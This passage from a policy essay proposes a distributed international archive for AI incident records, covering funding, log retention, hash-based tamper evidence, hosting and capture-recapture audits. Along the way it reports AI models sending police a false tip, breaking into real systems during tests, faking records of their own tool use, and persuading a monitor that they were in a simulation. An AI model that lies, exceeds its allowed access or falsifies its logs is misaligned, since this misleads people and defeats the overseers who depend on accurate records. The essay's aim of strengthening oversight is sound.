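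CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025), but for only 11 months (The Stack, *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*). By then a board member had announced a nonprofit to take over the list, and a computer security center in Luxembourg had launched a decentralised alternative. CISA and MITRE later renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry date. Sources say the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget (Brumfield, *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*).

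The list nearly lost its ability to accept new entries. Extra copies would have protected only the existing entries, which were never in much danger. A backup node should therefore be able to accept deposits and issue record numbers by itself, as each of the DNA databases can.

The other scare concerned NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. As the Trump administration planned deep budget cuts in 2025, NOAA employees and other American scientists asked for help from PANGAEA, a German archive run by the University of Bremen and the Alfred Wegener Institute. The institute's *University of Bremen and AWI Rescue Valuable U.S. Scientific Database* (2025) announced on 5 May that the copying had begun. According to Heise's *Trump's attack on science*, the first collections included data on more than four million earthquakes from 2150 BC to 1996. They also included a database of damage from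 over 23,000 earthquakes, which the responsible American agency had said it would stop supporting.

PANGAEA's *Data Rescue* describes how staff archived NOAA data sets that were due to go offline and replaced links to documents on NOAA's website with permanent links to their own copies. PANGAEA is a certified member of the World Data System, as SPP 2520's *PANGAEA* notes. That system succeeded the World Data Centers, including those NOAA had hosted. Routine duplication might have made PANGAEA's copying of NOAA data unnecessary.

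The rescue went fairly smoothly because the data were public and NOAA's staff wanted to save them. Nobody had set aside money for it, so the German institutions initially used their own staff and funds. The German Research Foundation later granted about €860,000, partly to cover work already done in 2025. The grant pays for three scientists to continue the work, according to a press release from the Alfred Wegener Institute. An AI developer in financial trouble might be much less helpful than NOAA, and its records would mostly be confidential, so the archive needs to have its copies before the trouble starts.

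Both cases suggest that each node should have a different main funder and enough in reserve to run for a year, so that it can hand over its records properly if the funder leaves. Developers could pay fees, but these should not be the main income of every node. If the same five companies paid for all three nodes, a downturn in the AI industry could make them all fail together.

### Evidence in the developers' own logs

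A node can copy only the records it receives. When an AI agent breaks its limits during an internal test, the developer's logs may be the only evidence, and the developer may delete them before noticing that anything went wrong. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and might never have done so if it had deleted transcripts after 30 days. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, other companies could find similar incidents only because they still had old logs to search.

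Few rules require developers to keep such logs for a set period. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, but that category does not cover every internal test of a frontier model. Anthropic's model filed its first visa application in May and the company disclosed it in October, so logs kept for six months would barely have lasted until the disclosure. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices for retaining evidence are voluntary, and GovAI wants legislators to close that gap.

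A reasonable rule would be to keep every agent transcript for a year and the transcripts of incidents and near misses permanently. When the archive lists a new kind of failure, developers should stop deleting old logs until they have searched them for that failure.

A duty to keep records can conflict with privacy law. European law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions for purposes such as legal claims and archiving in the public interest. Such a conflict arose in the United States in May 2025, when a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that this undermined its promises to users, and that autumn the court stopped requiring it to keep new conversations. Logs of internal tests usually contain little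 customer data, so developers could keep them for longer than ordinary conversations.

If every node automatically repeats a deletion made at one of them, a hacker or a court in one country can erase a record everywhere. Each node should instead wait, say, 30 days, check the reason for the deletion under its own law, and then decide whether to delete its copy. If it deletes a field, the catalogue entry should remain and give the reason. Because this delay would let personal data included by mistake stay in the archive longer, the nodes should hide such data immediately while they decide.

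#### Tamper-evident records

A developer could also alter its logs after an incident. A hash function lets the archive make this detectable without receiving the logs. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unknown transcript from its fingerprint.

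Each day, the developer would compute a fingerprint of that day's logs together with the previous day's fingerprint, and send the result to all the nodes. An investigator who asks in September for the logs of 3 March can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one the nodes received in March. If the developer has since removed an embarrassing command, the fingerprints will not match. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, the developer cannot drop a day from the sequence unnoticed.

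A matching fingerprint does not show that a log was accurate to begin with. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated had worked out how to fake records of their own tool use, and a fingerprint of a faked record would still match. Developers should therefore take the fingerprints within minutes, on a machine that the agents cannot reach. A fingerprint also cannot restore a deleted transcript, although it would prove that the developer once had it.

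#### The size of transcripts

Spacecraft data ended routine copying between the World Data Centers, and transcripts could end it for an AI archive that tried to copy all of them. If five developers each ran a million agent tests a day, and each transcript was one megabyte of text, about as long as two novels, they would produce 1.8 petabytes a year. The Japanese DNA database has 50 petabytes of storage, which could hold 27 years of these transcripts.

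Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen produce far more data. If screenshots brought each transcript to 100 megabytes, the five developers would fill the same 50 petabytes in 100 days, and there would be three copies to pay for.

Incidents need far less space. Fifty incidents a year, each with 1,000 transcripts of 100 megabytes, would come to five terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The nodes should copy the transcripts of incidents and deposited evaluations, and leave the rest and their fingerprints with the developers. This resembles the World Data Centers' referral mode, except that the developer would have a duty to keep the originals. The deposit agreement should also specify who takes over the logs if the developer goes bankrupt.

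### Which institutions could host a node

Each extra copy of a confidential field is another place from which it could leak, a risk the IGY's planners did not face because their data were open. If every node has a 1% yearly chance of a leak, a field that stays confidential for two years has a 2% chance of leaking from one node and a 5.9% chance of leaking from at least one of three. Over 50 years, those chances rise to 39.5% and 78%. Three copies therefore seem acceptable for an attack method that will stay confidential only for months, but not for a biological hazard that may stay confidential permanently.

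Government AI institutes have the technical staff and secure buildings to hold such material. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of the Commerce Department that helped write the October guidance. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although their division is meant to be independent. A developer might worry that a candid deposit would reach politicians within days, and foreign users might worry that the White House could close the node.

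The UK AI Security Institute is further from the American companies' regulators, but that distance also gives it less power over the companies. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Both institutes also test models, so they would be publishing judgements about companies whose secrets they keep. The FAA avoided a similar conflict by having NASA collect pilots' reports. Government institutes would probably be better users of the restricted tier than hosts of it.

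Universities and public research centers are more independent and have often kept data for a long time. PANGAEA shows that they can also act quickly. But they are used to sharing data, and few have guarded material that foreign intelligence services would want. They also tend to depend on grants. A university node would need a secure facility for restricted fields and a funder willing to commit for ten years or more.

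A Chinese node is the hardest choice. The Soviet center was valuable in 1957 because no American decision could close it. A Chinese node would have the same advantage and would make deposits from Chinese developers more likely. China left the IGY but later set up its own group of World Data Centers. More recently, the Japanese DNA database began copying records from China's National Genomics Data Center on a large scale. Ara and colleagues report that by the summer of 2025 the copied records covered 15,880 projects and nearly 723,000 samples.

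Those precedents involve open data. American developers would almost certainly refuse to send details of unfixed security flaws to a host in China, where the law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese node could still hold the catalogue, the open fields and the fingerprints. Storing an encrypted copy of the restricted fields there, with the key kept elsewhere, would add protection against loss, but the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are a reason not to rely on encryption to keep those fields secret for decades.

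Political conflict might also end the exchange. The Arctic Institute's *Arctic Data Sets of Global Importance* (2025) reports that many research agreements between Russia and Western countries, including some on scientific data, have ended since 2022. If each node copies new records as they arrive, a break would stop the updates but leave both sides with all the records shared up to that date.

One workable arrangement would have three main nodes, at a university in the United States, a public research center in the EU and a public institute in Japan, plus a Chinese node for open material.

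| Part of the record | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Catalogue, open fields and fingerprints | All four nodes |
| Attack methods, trade secrets and test questions, while closed | The three main nodes |
| Biological and chemical hazards | Two of the main nodes, on computers with no internet connection |
| Transcripts unrelated to a deposit | The developer, for at least a year |

Records of biological and chemical hazards would be more likely to be lost with two copies than with three. That risk is worth accepting, because leaking a record of how to make a weapon would do more harm than losing it.

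### What the Manchester Compact could add

In 1957 a committee of scientists could set up the centers by inviting national academies to host them. The nodes of an AI archive would need more help from governments, such as protecting deposits from seizure or letting restricted fields cross borders. The most likely occasion for governments to agree on this is Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

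Two of the proposal's four parts are close to the purpose of an archive. One would have developers be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and the other would let independent experts check how developers manage those risks. The remaining two concern human control of AI and its use for good. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

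The announcement does not mention an archive or say who would receive the incident reports. If each country's reports went only to its own government, the Compact would repeat the main weakness of the California and EU laws, which do little to inform other developers. Three additions would make the Compact much more useful: a common format for reports, a promise by each host country not to seize or censor the records at its node, and permission to copy those records to the other nodes.

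Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements inside the British government among the obstacles. Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, it would therefore be asking other countries to accept reporting duties that it has not put into a dedicated law at home.

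The archive could begin with a promise from the three or four countries that host nodes, rather than from the whole G20. Burnham has also spoken of a coalition of willing countries. The United States would be the most important host, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American and could hardly send restricted records abroad against their government's wishes. If the US government refused, the other nodes could still open with the catalogue and whatever the developers were free to publish.

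## Judging whether the archive works

During the IGY, World Data Center managers counted the pieces of data they received and exchanged. Such counts can expose a gap, as when WDC-B's 1960 tally listed no rocket or satellite data. But a total doesn't show how much is missing, whether the records are accurate or whether anyone reads them. An independent auditor or other overseer of an AI archive would need at least five tests.

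| Test | What the overseer does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compares deposits with incidents that outsiders found, and audits developers' logs | Outsiders keep finding incidents that nobody deposited |
| Delay | Compares the dates on which each incident happened, came to light and reached the archive | Most deposits arrive after a news story |
| Accuracy | Checks a random sample of records against the transcripts | Outsiders find errors that depositors never correct |
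| Recoverability | Switches off a node and restores random records from the others | A record is missing, or nobody can open it |
| Use | Counts the repairs, tests and studies that draw on the records | Deposits grow, but nobody acts on them |

### Completeness

Nobody has a full list of AI incidents to compare the archive with. Capture–recapture estimation avoids the need for one by comparing two incomplete lists. The Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen developed it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

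Suppose developers deposit 60 incidents in a year. Outsiders, such as journalists, victims and independent testers, find 40 on their own, and 15 of those are also in the archive. The archive therefore holds 37.5% of the incidents outsiders found. If those 40 are a fair sample of all incidents, the archive should hold about 37.5% of the total, which would then be about 60 / 0.375 = 160. The two lists together contain 85 different incidents, so about 75 would be in neither.

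The margin of error is wide because the numbers are so small. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version of the formula for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 155 incidents, with a 95% interval from about 105 to 205, so the deposits could cover from 29% to 57% of incidents.

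The method can work well. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) applied it to deaths from work accidents in Norway. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimated total of 246. Adding two more registers brought the combined count to 246 as well. The exact match was partly luck, because another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265 and all four could have missed some deaths. The inspectorate had only 70% of the known cases, even though the law required employers to report them.

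#### When the lists are not independent

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for AI, because a developer risks less by depositing an incident that is already in the news, and much of the news comes from developers' own announcements.

Suppose there are 160 incidents, but the overlap is 30 because developers prefer to deposit incidents already in the news. The estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, so deposits appear to cover 75% of incidents when they still cover 38%. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of reporting in Belgium, describes the same risk. The microbiologists who supplied its second list of cases were also legally required to report cases to the first, which could have made official reporting look more complete than it was.

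The estimate can also be too high. If outside researchers concentrate on incidents that developers are hiding, the overlap might be only six. The estimated total would then be 400 incidents, and deposits would appear to cover just 15% of them.

Too much overlap seems the likelier problem. An overseer should therefore treat a result of 38% as a serious warning, but should not be very reassured by a result of 90%. A developer could even get a perfect score by depositing every incident the press had found and nothing else.

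A third list helps to show whether the first two depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. The third list could be the confidential reports that state regulators receive, which officials could compare with the archive without publishing. It could also be a list of incidents that testers saw themselves. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK AISI's 43 test runs. The institute did not have to rely on Anthropic to find the problem, and it published a report on 4 August.

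Adding more lists does not remove the need for an assumption. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that models can fit the same lists equally well and still give completely different totals. It advises against publishing any estimate without a defensible assumption about the missing cases. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents whose true number of actions was known. It usually worked when one source was a record of what the agents had changed, but nearly always failed when both sources were logs that lost data in the same outages.

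Matching the lists is also difficult. The Norwegian researchers could use national identity numbers, but AI incidents have no equivalent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The two databases define incidents slightly differently, and both sometimes treat several related events as one story. If the overseer failed to recognise three of the 15 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 160 to 200. The archive could reduce such errors by giving every incident a public number for journalists and researchers to cite.

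#### A developer with few reports

Suppose one developer deposits two incidents a year and a competitor of similar size deposits 20. The first may have safer models, or it may be concealing incidents or failing to notice them. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* describes a similar problem in England, where regulators used reporting rates to judge the relative safety of hospitals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues public disclosures about AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes and cannot measure a company's risk.

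An audit of the developer's logs can distinguish between these explanations. If auditors find an incident that staff had discussed but not deposited, the developer was silent. If they find one that nobody had noticed, its monitoring is poor. If a thorough search finds nothing, the developer is probably safe, at least for the kinds of failure the auditors looked for.

Reading transcripts at random would not be thorough enough. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found four incidents involving seven test runs. If each run had one transcript, an auditor would have to read about 167 million at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven. Anthropic instead scanned for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

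An earlier, narrower search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents. That incident happened in January, and staff found the missing set of transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Auditors should therefore start from a list of every test run and choose the transcripts themselves. They should also check that list against computing bills and network logs because, as Theodoro points out, tamper evidence cannot show that a log is complete.

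Auditors can test how well a search works by planting fake incidents in the logs. If the search finds 45 out of 50, it would probably have found most real ones too, but if it finds only ten, a report of no real incidents means very little. Some of the fakes should contain misleading reasoning by the model. Anthropic found that a new monitoring system would have missed the incident that most worried the company, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor.

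### Delay

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. The company had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October.

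Detecting the false tip took 72 days, and reporting it to the police took another nine. A law requiring notice on the day of discovery would have saved those nine days, but saving the other 72 would have required better monitoring. The police could not have raised the alarm, because their system had marked the tip as spam. They found it in their records only after Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

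Nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline, if either law had covered the tip.

Judging developers by their average detection time can make one look worse for searching harder. Suppose a developer finds five incidents, each ten days after it happened, then searches its old logs and finds one that is 200 days old. Its average rises from ten days to about 42, even though the archive should encourage such searches. The median stays at ten, so the overseer should use the median and list discoveries from old logs separately.

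Recent results will also look too good, because the archive will not yet include incidents that take longer to find. At the end of December, for example, it can only include November incidents that developers found in less than two months. A fair comparison would use the share of each month's known incidents that the developer found within, say, 30 days, calculated a year later.

### Accuracy and recoverability

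An honest first account can be wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic described three of its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they thought the real internet was a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had shown bias in discounting strong evidence that the internet was real, and said it should not have based such strong claims about their beliefs on what they wrote. It also gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

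Corrections like this are a good sign, and an overseer should not count them against a developer. It would be more worrying if investigators checked a sample and found errors that the depositor had known about for months. The test should also cover the archive's own work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. Two reviewers could separately classify the same 50 records, and frequent disagreement would mean the definitions are unclear.

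*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) calls some uncertainty about incidents unavoidable, including uncertainty about their cause and the extent of the harm. A record that lists the cause as "unknown" can be more accurate than one that names a cause without evidence.

Recoverability is easier to test because restoring a lost copy either succeeds or fails. Once a year, the overseer could take one node offline without warning, ask the others to restore 150 random records, and compare the fingerprints. If 2% of the records were damaged, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one damaged record. The drill should include restricted fields, since nobody can read even a perfect copy if the only person with the key has left. The remaining nodes should also accept a new deposit while that node is offline.

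### Use

Scientists did not use most of the IGY data at the time, and much of it remains buried in archives. By the end of the 1960s, the centers had the largest collection of environmental data in the history of geophysics up to that point. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science attributes the difficulty of using it to its volume and variety. The holdings included numbers, curves, maps and pictures, mostly in analog form, and computers came late to the centers. The Americans mainly looked for ways to make the material computer-readable. The Soviets were equally interested in searching it on microfilm, partly because microfilm equipment was easier to get than computers.

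Counting the items received probably did not help the World Data Centers, since it gave managers a reason to collect more whether or not anyone could find them later. An AI archive that reported only its number of deposits could give its managers the same incentive.

The IGY data saw little use at first, but as concern about the environment grew, people began to see the collection as a source of answers to new questions. AI records may have less time to prove useful, since a developer can replace a model within months. Some lessons, such as how an agent escapes from a badly configured test, should remain useful after the model is replaced.

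The volume of data is less of an obstacle now that AI systems can read millions of transcripts, but its variety is still a problem. The archive would need fixed fields, a common list of failure types and one search page for all nodes, so that an engineer could find, for example, every case where a practice website failed and the agent moved to the real one. Hoefer suggests that a body of reports could show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Finding these patterns also requires money for researchers, because most developers will look only for failures that affect their own products.

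Downloads are a poor measure of an archive's use, because one program can download everything without anyone reading it. A better measure is the number of tests and repairs that its records lead to. Anthropic, for example, built a test inspired partly by its competitor OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and ran it on its own models, along with simulations of its own incidents. In one of those simulations, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. An overseer could ask depositors each year for a list of tests and repairs prompted by the archive, and an empty list would suggest that the archive isn't working well.

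### How the alternatives compare

The same tests apply to three simpler designs: a single government repository, a club open only to AI companies, and a public database built from press reports.

| Test | Government repository | Industry-only club | Press database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Strong where the law requires reports and officials audit logs | Unknown unless members publish counts | Covers many companies, but few near misses or internal tests |
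| Delay | Deadlines of hours or days, once a developer finds the incident | Potentially hours, for threats that members share | Nothing until the story becomes public |
| Accuracy | Officials can demand evidence | Engineers can exchange technical detail, but no outsider checks it | Limited by what reporters can learn |
| Recoverability | One government can close or lose it | Depends on members staying on good terms | Anyone can keep a copy |
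| Use | Mostly by officials | By members' engineers | By anyone, but with little technical detail |

A government repository is better than a distributed archive at getting reports from unwilling developers, because a government can fine them and search their logs, while an archive can only exclude them. It is also safer for information about biological and chemical hazards, since it keeps fewer copies that could leak. These advantages depend on the law. California's threshold excluded the Hugging Face breach, and Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. A government can also receive a report without passing the lesson on to other developers, as GovAI found in the EU.

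An industry-only club is probably the fastest way to warn competitors about an attack in progress, because a few security engineers who know one another can share the details within hours, without first filling in nine fields. Members may also be more candid if no regulator or journalist can read what they write. But outsiders cannot judge whether the club works, and its members may all benefit from hiding an embarrassing failure.

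The main advantage of a press database over the club and the distributed archive is that it needs no cooperation from developers. It is also cheap, already exists, and includes harm caused by companies that would never join an archive of frontier developers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses such data to compare 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed to investors. It also warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies.

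The Philadelphia tip would have been a hard case for all of them. It caused no injury or major damage, so a repository with California's threshold would not have required a report. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not clearly cover such cases, and a press database would have had no record of it until Anthropic announced it in October. A distributed archive with the broader definition of an incident would probably have accepted it, but no earlier than 28 September, when Anthropic found it. The archive could have shortened the 72 days only if another developer had already deposited a similar case and that case had prompted Anthropic to search its logs.

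A distributed archive would still need a separate press database, because the completeness test depends on a list that developers do not control. The two should have different staff and funders. If the press database copied entries from the archive, the overlap between the lists would grow, and the 38% in the example would rise even if no developer deposited more.
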